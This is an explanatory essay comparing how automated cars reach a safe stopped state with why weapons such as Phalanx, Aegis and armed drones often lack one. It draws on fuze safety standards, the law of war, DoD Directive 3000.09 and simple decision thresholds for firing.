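# Why weapons often lack a safe state, unlike automated cars that can stop

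## What a safe state is, in a car and in a weapon

In safety engineering, a safe state is a condition that a machine can enter and remain in at an accepted level of risk. A robotaxi can usually reach one. If a sensor fails on a motorway, the car can pull onto the hard shoulder, brake gently to a halt and switch on its hazard lights, and its passengers can wait there for help. A safe state is harder to find for a gun that protects a warship from missiles. Suppose its radar detects an object that may be an anti-ship missile or a friendly aircraft, 6 kilometres away and closing at 300 metres a second. The crew has 20 seconds before it arrives. The crew and the system can both hold fire, but if the object is a missile, it will keep coming.

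The difference matters most for ship defences such as Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, and Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system. It matters especially in point defence, the short-range defence of one ship or site against weapons already approaching it. Munitions already in flight raise a related difficulty because they cannot stop and wait as a car can. Part of the trouble is that car engineers and weapon engineers mostly mean different things by "safety".

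### How a car gives up driving

Most of the terms for cars come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually cited as J3016. It sorts automation into six levels. At Level 3 the system drives but may prompt a person to take over, while at Levels 4 and 5 it cannot rely on a person to take over.

A fallback is what a system does, including handing over control, when it fails or leaves its validated conditions. Those conditions are the targets, surroundings and sensor inputs with which its makers have shown it to work. The nearest term for cars is the operational design domain, which covers the roads, weather, hours and traffic for which the makers designed the system. FAME's *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024), an entry in an EU-funded vocabulary, gives the J3016 definition of fallback. Either the user responds by driving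 on or stopping the car, or the automated system responds by stopping it. Driving and fallback count as separate functions, and a system that can do one may be unable to do the other.

J3016 calls the stop a minimal risk condition and defines it as a stable, stopped condition to which a user or the automated system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, has nearly the same wording but covers a "collision or other loss". In January 2020 BSI had described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". By June 2020 the stop only had to "reduce the risk", so despite the name, it no longer had to minimise it. The form of the stop varies with the fault and the place. BSI suggests that a highway car with a minor sensor fault stop on the hard shoulder, and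 that a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor) stop immediately.

A car reaches its safe state through a minimal risk manoeuvre. ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), sets requirements for the two simplest types, a straight stop and an in-lane stop. Stops on the road shoulder form a separate class. ISO treats the manoeuvre as a last countermeasure. The car may break a traffic rule to lower the risk, and it aims for the safest achievable stop rather than the quickest. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the system cannot return to normal driving on its own. Because the industry has no general agreement on how to classify the cases, ISO gives no method for detecting a failure or for deciding to begin the manoeuvre, and that decision is most of the problem for a weapon.

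The terminology for a car's safe state is still changing. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules require manufacturers to show that their systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UNECE's *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139 (GTR)* would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in an annex table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", and "mitigated" is probably the more accurate word.

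### Minimal risk and accepted risk

Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, define a safe state as one in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". This definition presupposes a threshold of risk above which people call the system unsafe. A minimal risk condition is the state a car reaches after its safety mechanisms have acted, whatever risk remains. That risk may still exceed what people accept, for instance when the car has stopped in a live lane. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, a study of remotely driven cars, adopt this distinction and avoid the phrase "safe condition" partly because of it. Stolte and colleagues found that a draft of one ISO standard equated the two ideas, while an ISO technical report kept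 them apart. The distinction also matters for reporting, because the UN text does not require a report when a car reaches its minimal risk condition in an unsafe place, as SAE International's *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026) points out.

A critique from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society argues that if the minimal risk condition is whatever state the system can reach, every system always reaches it and the term sets no standard. The critique proposes separating the attainable condition from the expected one. If a car loses its sensors when it hits a deer, the attainable condition may be no better than stopping in its lane. The expected condition is still stopping on the shoulder, since the road and the rest of the car would have allowed it, so the automated system has failed.

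Engineers also classify systems by what happens after a fault. For a combination of faults *f*, Stolte and colleagues assign a system the value *o(f)* = 1 if it is in a safe state and still does its job, 0 if it is in a safe state but has stopped doing its job, and −1 otherwise. A fail-safe design scores 0, as when a faulty electric steering motor stops applying torque and leaves the car in a safe state. A fail-operational design, used where ending the function would be dangerous, scores 1 and keeps full performance. For example, a steer-by-wire system, which steers through electronics alone, can have a second motor strong enough to supply all the torque the car needs. A degraded mode also scores 1, but with reduced functions, range or authority. The limp-home mode of a combustion engine, for instance, lets the driver finish the trip slowly.

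The limp motor is harmless only because the other motor still steers the car. Without that second motor, the same response to the same fault would leave a moving car that nobody can steer. Stolte and colleagues therefore argue that engineers can judge whether a state is safe only by looking at the neighbouring systems as well.

The definition is for road vehicles, but the point also applies to the ship's gun. Read literally, the definition is too narrow to be useful, because it would count a gun that doesn't fire as being in a safe state when all the risk comes from the missile. A limp steering motor doesn't push the car anywhere, but no engineer would call the car safe for that reason. A gun that doesn't fire scores 0 if the system is the gun alone, but −1 if the system is the ship and nothing else can stop an incoming missile.

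### What "safe" means at each stage of a weapon's life

Military engineers define harm more broadly than car engineers do. In the car standard that Stolte and colleagues build on, harm means injury to people. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) adds "damage to or loss of equipment or property" and damage to the environment. Any working weapon causes harm of this kind when it hits its target, so in practice the definition has to be limited to unintended harm. What counts as unintended changes over the weapon's life.

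| Stage | What "safe" means | What stopping does |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | Heat, shock or static electricity does not set off the explosive | Nothing; the weapon is already inactive |
| Armed (loaded, powered, able to fire) | No release without a command | Returns the weapon to storage conditions, at the price of readiness |
| Searching | The system does not pick out the wrong objects | Leaves a gap in the watch |
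| Tracking | No fire at the wrong object, and no hit from a real attacker | Prevents the first harm and may permit the second |
| Released (the munition has left its launcher, barrel or aircraft) | No explosion near the launcher, and no stray course | Requires an abort, that is, stopping or diverting the munition, if its design allows one |
| Terminal (the last approach) | The warhead functions at the intended target and nowhere else | Leaves debris or an unexploded munition somewhere |

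Stopping does little harm in the upper rows. From tracking onwards, the consequences depend on what the weapon is for. If a drone breaks off its pursuit of a truck, usually the truck just gets away, but if a gun stops defending a ship, the ship may be lost.

"Armed" can describe a launcher or a missile's fuze, the part that sets off the explosive. The fuze arms only after launch, so a launcher can be armed while the fuze of the missile inside it is not. Weapon engineers usually use "safe" in the sense set by the rules for arming fuzes.

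### How a fuze stays safe

Most fuzes of the First World War and earlier had a single safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to go off unintentionally. *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), a briefing on the history, dates the requirement for two independent arming environments to the fuzes of the Second World War. The American rules are now in the Department of Defense's MIL-STD-1316, whose current revision is *Fuze Design, Safety Criteria for* (2017).

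*Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* (Fowler, 1999) describes how engineers at the US Navy's China Lake laboratory had designed these devices for three decades. In the basic device, a barrier sits between a small, sensitive detonator and the less sensitive explosives that lead to the warhead. If the detonator fires by accident, the barrier blocks the shock. Arming the device moves the barrier out of the way. At least two independent safety features hold the barrier in place until each detects a different physical condition, and at least one of those conditions must arise after the munition has started to move. Launch acceleration is a nearly ideal condition, because a missile experiences nothing like it in a truck or a magazine. The device then delays arming until the munition has left the safe-separation envelope, the space around the launcher in which an explosion would endanger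 the crew.

Before the arming sequence begins, the safety system must not fail more than once in a million opportunities. Engineers cannot practically verify so small a rate by testing, which is one reason for having two safety features. If each fails once in a thousand opportunities, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million (10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶). Two locks that depend on one housing are not independent. The method has a good record in the Navy's Mark Series, which dates from 1957. Fowler counts over 175,000 devices without a safety failure.

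A fuze of this kind is fail-safe in the strict sense. Its design favours staying unarmed when a component breaks, and a fuze that stays unarmed because it senses the wrong launch conditions has worked correctly, even though the munition is now useless. Northrop Grumman's *Electronic Fuzes Advance Modern Weapon Systems*, a manufacturer's account, claims that once armed, a mechanical fuze stays armed forever, even as a dud, while an electronic one becomes safe again as soon as it loses power. An earlier revision of the standard, the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E*, required electrically initiated fuzes to lose their firing energy within 30 minutes of a fuze failure or the end of their arming life. Such a rule protects whoever finds the munition later, but it doesn't help during an engagement that lasts 20 seconds.

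Fowler notes that the requirements of MIL-STD-1316 normally do not apply to target detection, so a missile that leaves its launcher cleanly, arms on schedule and destroys an airliner may have had a safe fuze. He also notes that designers sometimes have to compromise the safe-separation envelope, because a target that survives may fire back at the launcher. Even in fuze design, one of the most conservative areas of weapons engineering, a warhead that does not explode can endanger its own side.

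### When a target recogniser leaves its validated conditions

A learned target recogniser is software that engineers train on labelled examples, such as radar returns or infrared images, until it classifies new ones well enough. They then test it to measure its error rates, which apply only to inputs like those in the tests. An unfamiliar decoy, an odd pattern of sea clutter or a damaged antenna can produce inputs unlike those. The software will normally still return a label and a confidence score, but the measured error rates no longer apply, and a high score may be only weak evidence that the label is correct.

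Engineers can add a monitor that raises an alarm when incoming data differ too much from the data used in development. Even if the monitor were perfect, the crew would know after an alarm that the recogniser's answer is unreliable, but they still wouldn't know whether the track is a missile.

Let *p* be the probability that the track is a real missile, *H* the harm if it is real and the crew holds fire, and *W* the harm of firing at a friendly, civilian or otherwise unintended target. Assume that firing always stops a real missile. Firing then does less expected harm than holding fire when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*W*, or *p* > *W*/(*H* + *W*). If the two harms are equal, the crew should fire when *p* is above one half; if *H* is nine times *W*, when it is above one tenth. The alarm makes *p* harder to estimate but doesn't change *H* or *W*, so it can't settle whether to fire. For a car beside an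 empty shoulder, an unnecessary stop does little harm, so the alarm is almost enough reason to stop. The formula also leaves out a difficulty for the weapon's crew: *H* falls on them and *W* may fall on airline passengers, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other.

Brettin and colleagues propose limiting a vehicle's operating domain to situations where it can reach an adequate minimal risk condition, so that a car does not drive where it could not stop acceptably. A ship's crew cannot limit the use of its gun this way, because the attacker chooses when and where the ship needs the gun and has a strong incentive to choose untested conditions.

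There are four main views on what this implies. The first is that a weapon should hold fire when there is doubt, because missing a target usually does less harm than a wrongful engagement. The second is that point defence has no safe state, because holding fire can mean being hit. The third is that a stopped car is not safe either, so cars and weapons differ in degree. The fourth is that the fallback lies outside the weapon, in the crew, the other defences and the limits that commanders set on its use.

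## The view that a weapon in doubt should hold fire

According to the first view, weapons do have a safe state, which is holding fire, and it is easier to reach than a car's. A car has to brake, steer and find somewhere to stop, while a howitzer only has to remain unfired, which it can do for years. The enemy remains dangerous in the meantime, as it was before the howitzer arrived, but safety here means only that the weapon itself does no harm.

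The example of the limp steering motor showed the problem with drawing the boundary so tightly. Defenders of the view therefore need a reason to give less weight to the harm that a weapon fails to prevent, and the best one is that crews can correct some errors but not others.

### Errors that a crew can correct

If a drone's crew lets a real rocket launcher drive away, they may find it again the next day, but they can't undo killing a civilian by mistake. When one error is permanent and the other may be temporary, it makes sense to lean towards the temporary one, even if it happens more often as a result. Holding fire keeps open the choice to fire later, and economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value".

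The formula for the ship's gun, *p* > *W*/(*H* + *W*), weighed the harm *H* of holding fire at a real target against the harm *W* of a wrongful engagement, but it treated holding fire as final. Let *r* be the probability that the crew gets a second chance in time to prevent the harm, and assume that by then they know what the target is. Holding fire at a real target now has an expected cost of (1 − *r*)*H*, and the condition for firing becomes

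*p* > *W* / ((1 − *r*)*H* + *W*).

| Chance of a second opportunity (*r*) | Fire if *p* is above, when *H* = *W* | Fire if *p* is above, when *H* = 9*W* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

When a second chance is almost certain, the crew should hold fire unless they are almost certain of the target, even if losing it for good would do nine times as much harm as a wrongful engagement. Without a second chance, the formula reduces to the earlier one.

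The usual argument for holding fire, that killing is irreversible, is incomplete, because a ship sunk after its crew held fire is as permanent a loss as an airliner shot down by mistake. The case for holding fire depends on the crew having a second chance to decide, which helps only if they learn something in the meantime. If the launcher looks just as ambiguous the next day, they have delayed the decision without improving it.

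Automation adds a reason for caution that the formula leaves out. A gunner who mistakes a tractor for a launcher makes one mistake, but if a target recogniser does the same, every weapon running that software is liable to repeat the error until somebody notices. Holding fire after the first doubtful case gives engineers a chance to find the fault before it causes more deaths.

### The legal duty to call off an attack

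The view also has support in the law of war. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military or has special protection. They must also do so if they can expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.

Under Article 50(1), attackers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) sets a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If attackers are unsure whether the enemy is using such an object for military action, they must presume that it is not.

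The duty to cancel an attack also applies to defensive fire, because Article 49(1) defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". A crew that shoots at an approaching aircraft is therefore carrying out an attack, even if the other side started the fighting.

These rules don't fully fit the case of the ship's gun. Article 52(3) covers objects whose normal purpose is known but whose present use is in doubt, such as a school that may house a command post. The ship's crew doesn't know whether the radar track is an airliner or a missile, and the article contains no rule on which to presume. Article 49(3) also limits these rules largely to warfare that may affect civilians on land. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57(4) sets a looser standard, requiring "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses.

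States have added their own qualifications. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it stated that the presumption about persons applies only to substantial doubt and does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. In July 2023, however, the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This is close to the first view, although the available information includes the speed of an incoming track, such as 300 metres a second.

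The duty in Article 57(2)(b) begins when a problem "becomes apparent", and for most of the history of weapons, a person had to notice it. An autonomous weapon may select a target that its user never sees. In that case, either a sensor and software must detect the problem, or a supervisor must be watching and able to stop the attack.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian organisation that promotes compliance with the laws of war, published its position on autonomous weapons in May 2021 and repeated it in a submission to the UN Secretary-General in 2024. It recommends that states prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the rest. Under the restrictions, these weapons would attack only objects that are military by nature, for a limited time, over a limited area and where no civilians are present. People would supervise them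 and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time.

Deactivation lets a supervisor make a weapon hold fire. Most of the committee's other limits work earlier, by making doubt rarer or less harmful. If a weapon operates only where there are no airliners, *W* is small whatever mistakes the recogniser makes. The committee's position therefore does not depend on a deactivated weapon always being safe. A gun that fires only at incoming missiles could probably meet the committee's limit on targets.

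### The American rule on terminating an engagement

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains the closest thing in American policy to an automated car's fallback of stopping or handing over to a person. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match what commanders and operators intended. A system that cannot do so must end the engagement or get operator input before continuing.

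An earlier version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), had a similar rule. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, fairly reported that the core was unchanged in the new text, but some of the smaller changes matter here. The 2012 rule had a time limit but no limit on area. It also required a system to "seek" operator input, whereas the 2023 rule requires it to "obtain" input. A drone that requested input and received no reply had arguably complied with the 2012 rule, but under the 2023 rule it must terminate the engagement.

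The 2023 directive, however, omits a 2012 rule that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select and engage new targets on their own if they lose their communications link. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected. The practical difference is probably small, because a weapon that began choosing its own targets would no longer meet that definition and would normally need approval from senior officials.

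The most revealing addition is in the definition of "failure". For the Department of Defense, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives. The definition excludes achieving "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The drafters had evidently considered the strictest form of the first view and rejected it as a design goal. The definition again separates minimal risk from accepted risk, but here whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on the mission. The definition doesn't prevent a crew from holding fire in a particular case.

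### What terminating achieves

The directive defines neither "terminate" nor "engagement", and the rule's effect depends heavily on which engagement is in progress. In an offensive strike, terminating before release keeps the bomb on the aircraft and leaves the target and any nearby civilians as they were. Once the bomb is falling, terminating requires an abort, which many munitions do not allow.

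If a gun stops firing at an incoming missile, the missile keeps coming. Asking the operator also takes time, and the missile gets 300 metres closer every second.

The time limit is less useful in point defence than in a planned strike. A commander who plans a strike chooses the window, perhaps because the target will later be among civilians, so it makes sense to end the attack when the window closes. In point defence the attacker chooses the window, and a gun that cannot complete its engagement in time has usually failed already. Stopping it then only reduces the number of stray rounds that land nearby. The limit on area is more useful because it can stop a gun from firing across a friendly ship.

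The rule can also fail to trigger when the weapon misidentifies a target. A weapon can measure time with a clock and position with a navigation system, so it can detect fairly reliably when it has exceeded either limit. It has no comparable instrument for checking whether the recogniser has labelled a target correctly. Commanders could make the validated conditions one of the "operational constraints", and a monitor could then trigger termination when the inputs look unfamiliar. But if the recogniser confidently mislabelled a familiar-looking decoy, the weapon would still be within every limit and would carry on.

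The Pentagon applies the least scrutiny to the weapons for which terminating an engagement achieves the least. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, and the reviewers check for the termination rule before development. Operator-supervised weapons need no such review if they fire at equipment to defend crewed platforms and installations against sudden or massed attacks, though the termination rule still applies to them. A reasonable explanation is that the case for firing quickly is strongest for these weapons.

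The 2023 directive extended this exemption from senior review to the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, where the explanation is weaker. If a crew holds fire and loses a drone boat, *H* is mostly the price of the boat and whatever depended on it, while *W* may still be the loss of a planeload of people. The first view is therefore much stronger for these systems than for a crewed warship.

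Seeking operator input instead of terminating requires an operator who is available and paying attention. A Pentagon statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A person activates it and may supervise it, but nobody has to approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

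### A directive under revision

The rule may change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the defense secretary) 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. It also ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text probably still stands.

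The memorandum does not require the Pentagon to drop the rule on termination. It calls for AI systems that are controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. But it also defines a robust system as one that maintains its performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This definition is closer to a fail-operational design than to a car that is expected to stop when it leaves its operational design domain. The White House also wants to ensure that no company or adversary can disable AI systems on which US forces depend, though this provision would still allow an operator to switch them off.

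One week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona sent six questions to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He first asked how the new directive will prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and AI systems that recommend targets. He also asked how the Pentagon would balance rapid adoption against the risk of foreign manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. He warned that the United States could lose access to bases or airspace in allied countries after an incident. If he is right, *W* is larger than the casualties alone, and enemies will arrange some wrongful engagements.

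Congress may settle part of the matter. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft Senate defence bill that would require a means of intervention or termination and "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control". Manual control means handing over to a person, which is not what engineers mean by "fail-safe". The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which would give engineers better evidence about how often weapons misidentify targets. The House version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon.

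Neither version was law by mid-November. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the House had passed its bill by 216 votes to 212, the full Senate had not taken up its own, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise. Both bills expire if Congress does not enact a final version by 3 January 2027. The Pentagon's plans for using such weapons have firmer dates. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) cites a memo, obtained by Vincent, under which the command should reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027.

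### An armed drone that can wait

Holding fire when in doubt works well for a drone that has not released its munition. Suppose a drone with one missile is circling 8 kilometres from a road, with fuel for six more hours. Its camera shows a truck under a tarpaulin. The target recogniser labels the truck a rocket launcher, but a monitor flags the image as unlike the recogniser's training data. The crew estimates a 0.8 probability that the label is correct.

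Assume *H* and *W* are equal. The truck is driving along an open road and shows no sign of preparing to launch, so the crew estimates a 0.9 chance of a later opportunity. The threshold for firing is then 0.91, and they should hold fire. If this were their only chance, the threshold would be 0.50 and the same evidence would justify the shot.

The drone's crew keeps watching. If the driver stops at a building site and unloads pipes, waiting has used some fuel but avoided killing him. If the truck instead stops in a field and its crew raises launch rails, the probability that it is a launcher may rise to 0.97. The chance of a later opportunity to strike also falls, perhaps to 0.1, because the rockets may soon be in the air. That lowers the threshold for firing to about 0.53, so the drone's crew should fire.

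If the doubt never clears, the drone flies home and lands with its missile locked. In the terms used for cars, circling and flying home resemble the minimal risk manoeuvre, and the parked drone is in something like a minimal risk condition. Circling alone would not count as that condition, because the drone would eventually run out of fuel. The drone could crash on the flight home, but people accept that risk on every sortie.

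The legal and policy rules fit this case easily. Article 57(2)(b) requires the crew to suspend or cancel the attack if the truck turns out to be civilian. The crew suspends it while the drone circles and cancels it when the drone turns for home. If the time limit expires or the drone would have to leave its assigned area to follow the truck, it can terminate the engagement under Directive 3000.09, losing only the chance to attack. If the link to the crew fails, the drone can return on its own without choosing another target.

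### The cost of waiting

This argument holds only when waiting does little harm. If the truck's rockets were already falling on a platoon that had asked for the strike, the drone could still fly home safely, but its second chance might come after the harm was done. A crew that kept using the threshold of 0.91 would be protecting the people near the truck by leaving the platoon in danger. That may sometimes be right, but the crew could no longer defend the choice by saying that they can always strike tomorrow.

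The same dispute arises over whether to field a weapon at all. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons, though he accepted that the weapons might prove critical to national defence. His argument applies the view that a weapon in doubt should hold fire to a whole class of weapons, and it is most persuasive if the country can safely wait for better ones.

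According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memo that Hegseth signed in September 2026 says commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone weapons, and whoever rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memo concerns approvals that take days or months, and it does not change the rules for using the weapons. Still, under the memo the person who refuses has to justify the decision, whereas under the presumptions in Additional Protocol I the person who wants to shoot does.

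An enemy can also exploit a rule that a weapon in doubt must hold fire. Gallego worried about manipulation that makes a weapon fire at the wrong target. An attacker who knows the rule has just as much reason to create doubt, for instance by flying a missile along an airliner's route or by jamming the radar just enough to trigger the monitor. Such tricks gain the truck a few hours against the circling drone, but they may be enough for an attack to succeed against a ship with 20 seconds to respond.

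## The view that point defence has no safe state

According to the second view, a ship under missile attack has no safe state like that of a car stopped on the hard shoulder. The crew can fire at an approaching object or hold fire, and people may die either way. Someone who holds this view can agree that a drone circling above a truck that may not be a valid target should wait, but thinks waiting is not a safe state for a weapon whose job is to stop something already on its way.

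### Why stopping works for a car

Stopping usually makes a car safer because the car's own motion is the main hazard, it has time and somewhere to stop, and nobody is trying to hit it.

A two-tonne car at 30 metres a second has about 900 kilojoules of kinetic energy, all of which its brakes can remove. A 600-kilogram missile approaching a ship at 300 metres a second has thirty times as much, not counting its warhead, and the ship's point defence does not slow the missile by holding fire. The ship could stop its engines, but a stationary ship is, if anything, easier to hit.

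A car that loses a sensor on a motorway may need ten seconds to reach the shoulder, where it is out of the traffic. A ship's crew may have longer, but a guided missile can follow the ship wherever they take it.

Drivers who come up behind a stopped car brake or steer round it because they want to avoid a crash, whereas an attacker will still try to hit a ship that has stopped firing. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, contrasts war with stock markets. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent in minutes, American regulators pursued circuit breakers that halt trading if prices fall too fast. War has no referee who can call a time out. Scharre argues from this that militaries need fail-safe measures of their own, but the contrast also supports the view that point defence has no safe state. A circuit breaker works because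 it stops every trader at once, but a ship that holds fire doesn't stop the attacker.

### How Phalanx finds and fires at a target

Phalanx, a 20-millimetre Gatling gun with its own radars, is the last of a ship's guns and missiles to engage. The U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021) describes it as an inner layer of defence against missiles, aircraft and small craft that have got past the fleet's other defences. It can run an entire engagement by itself.

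Phalanx first uses a search radar to pick up moving objects and filter out stationary ones. It then evaluates whether a moving object is a threat. If so, a second radar follows the target closely enough to aim the gun. The system draws 18 kilowatts while searching and 70 while tracking, according to the manufacturer's brochure, General Dynamics' *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System* (2024). Phalanx then fires, assesses whether it has destroyed the target, and ceases fire. Separate systems usually perform these steps, according to an older description, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*.

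Against missiles and aircraft, the Phalanx gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute, which would empty its 1,550-round magazine in about 21 seconds, so it is important that it ceases fire promptly. But ceasing fire is not equivalent to a car's minimal risk manoeuvre, because Phalanx does it after finishing a job, while a car performs the manoeuvre when it can no longer do its job.

For air targets, the crew can choose an automatic or a manual mode and control the gun from a local or a remote panel, according to *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, a naval training text. Manual mode protects friendly aircraft from an automatic mistake but uses up seconds. Crews may also be able to program Phalanx to look only for certain things, such as objects moving at the speed of a rocket, according to industry sources quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*,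 a report on the 1987 attack on the frigate USS Stark. An airliner cruises at about 250 metres a second, so a speed filter easily separates it from a missile at 1,000 metres a second but is less help with one at 300.

### How Aegis crews control automatic fire

Aegis defends a much larger area with longer-range missiles. The Naval Sea Systems Command, which manages the Navy's ship systems, says that Aegis computers merge data from several sensors into a single track for each object, operators select a weapon, and the system calculates when and where to intercept.

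The crew can choose among four settings for how much of this to automate. Paul Scharre describes them in *Army of None* (2018), his book on autonomous weapons. For the book, he visited an Aegis simulation centre, where his guide was Captain Galluch, a former commander of the destroyer USS Ramage.

| Setting | What the system does | What the crew must do before a missile leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays radar tracks | Direct the whole engagement |
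| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Decide to fire |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the process | Take a positive action to fire |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any threat that meets its parameters | Nothing further once they have enabled firing, though they can intervene |

Crews apply the settings through doctrine statements, rules that define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. One ship can use several at once, such as Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which may give less warning. A board of officers and senior enlisted sailors begins writing the statements months before a deployment. Only the captain can activate them or delegate that power in writing.

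The crew can work around the shortage of time by deciding in advance what evidence will justify firing, when they have intelligence reports and weeks to discuss them. During the attack, the computer only has to check whether a track meets those criteria. This is sensible, but the crew have to predict what an attack will look like, and the attacker has a reason to do something they didn't predict.

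Even in Auto-Special, the ship cannot fire a missile until someone turns the key of the Fire Inhibit Switch, a hardware cutout. While the switch's light is red or the key is out, no voltage can reach the weapons. Turning the key to the right turns the light green and makes the weapons live. When a ship arrives in a new region, the crew keep the switch at red, activate their doctrine and check whether anything in the area would have made the ship fire. This extends the validated conditions to local peacetime traffic, but not to an attack. In the engagements Scharre watched, the tactical action officer turned the key back to red as soon as the missile had launched.

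A ship's overall readiness adds further barriers to firing. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Weapon Posture 1*, a copy of a naval training slide, a crew cannot fire any weapon from postures 3, 2 or 1 until operators move the system into a more tactical mode.

A red key is arguably a better safe state than any a car has. The crew can reach it almost instantly and stay in it indefinitely, and it doesn't depend on software. Galluch was comfortable sailing for months at a time with no doctrine active. However, the key only prevents the ship from harming others and gives it no protection against a missile.

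The way Aegis handles its own faults supports the second view. *Fire Control Systems*, another naval training text, describes built-in tests that monitor the equipment. When they detect a failure, the system switches to backups and keeps operating, which is known as fail-operational design. If the designers had thought Aegis was safe when off, they could have let it shut itself down. But backups help only with broken equipment. If a target recogniser is outside its validated conditions, a second computer running the same software will give the same wrong label.

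### How much time the crew has

The curve of the earth hides a low-flying missile until it is fairly close. The distance in kilometres at which a ship's radar can first detect it is about

*d* = 4.12(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂),

where *h*₁ is the height of the antenna and *h*₂ the height of the missile, both in metres. If radar waves travelled in straight lines the factor would be 3.57, but the atmosphere normally bends them slightly downwards, which extends the range. For an antenna at 15 metres and a missile at 5 metres, *d* is 4.12 × (3.87 + 2.24), or about 25 kilometres.

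A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers about 25 kilometres in 84 seconds, and one travelling at 1,000 metres a second covers it in 25. The Phalanx gun has a reach of roughly 1.5 kilometres, which gives it 5 seconds to fire about 375 rounds at the slower missile, or 1.5 seconds to fire about 110 at the faster one. Some of those rounds will be too late, because they take time to arrive and because wreckage from a missile destroyed very close to the ship can still hit it.

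The crew in the opening example had 20 seconds because the object was only 6 kilometres away when they started. If it came over the horizon at 25 kilometres, 64 seconds had already passed.

A taller mast helps only modestly, because the formula uses the square root of the antenna's height. Doubling that height to 30 metres adds less than 7 kilometres, which gives the crew 22 more seconds against the slower missile and under 7 more against the faster one. The 25-kilometre figure is also only a guide. Air and sea temperature, humidity, wind and waves strongly affect how radar energy travels, according to CIMSEC, a maritime security forum. A crew may therefore detect the missile later than the formula suggests.

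For comparison, Scharre reports that sailors in an Aegis simulator took well under a minute to launch a missile manually. Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half, and Auto-Special took only a few heartbeats. The table uses 40, 15 and 5 seconds, which are guesses that fit his description, and it assumes the crew start the moment the missile crosses the horizon.

| Setting | Assumed time to launch | Distance left, missile at 300 m/s | Distance left, missile at 1,000 m/s |
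|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 40 s | 13 km | None; it hit 15 seconds earlier |
| Semi-Auto | 15 s | 21 km | 10 km |
| Auto-Special | 5 s | 24 km | 20 km |

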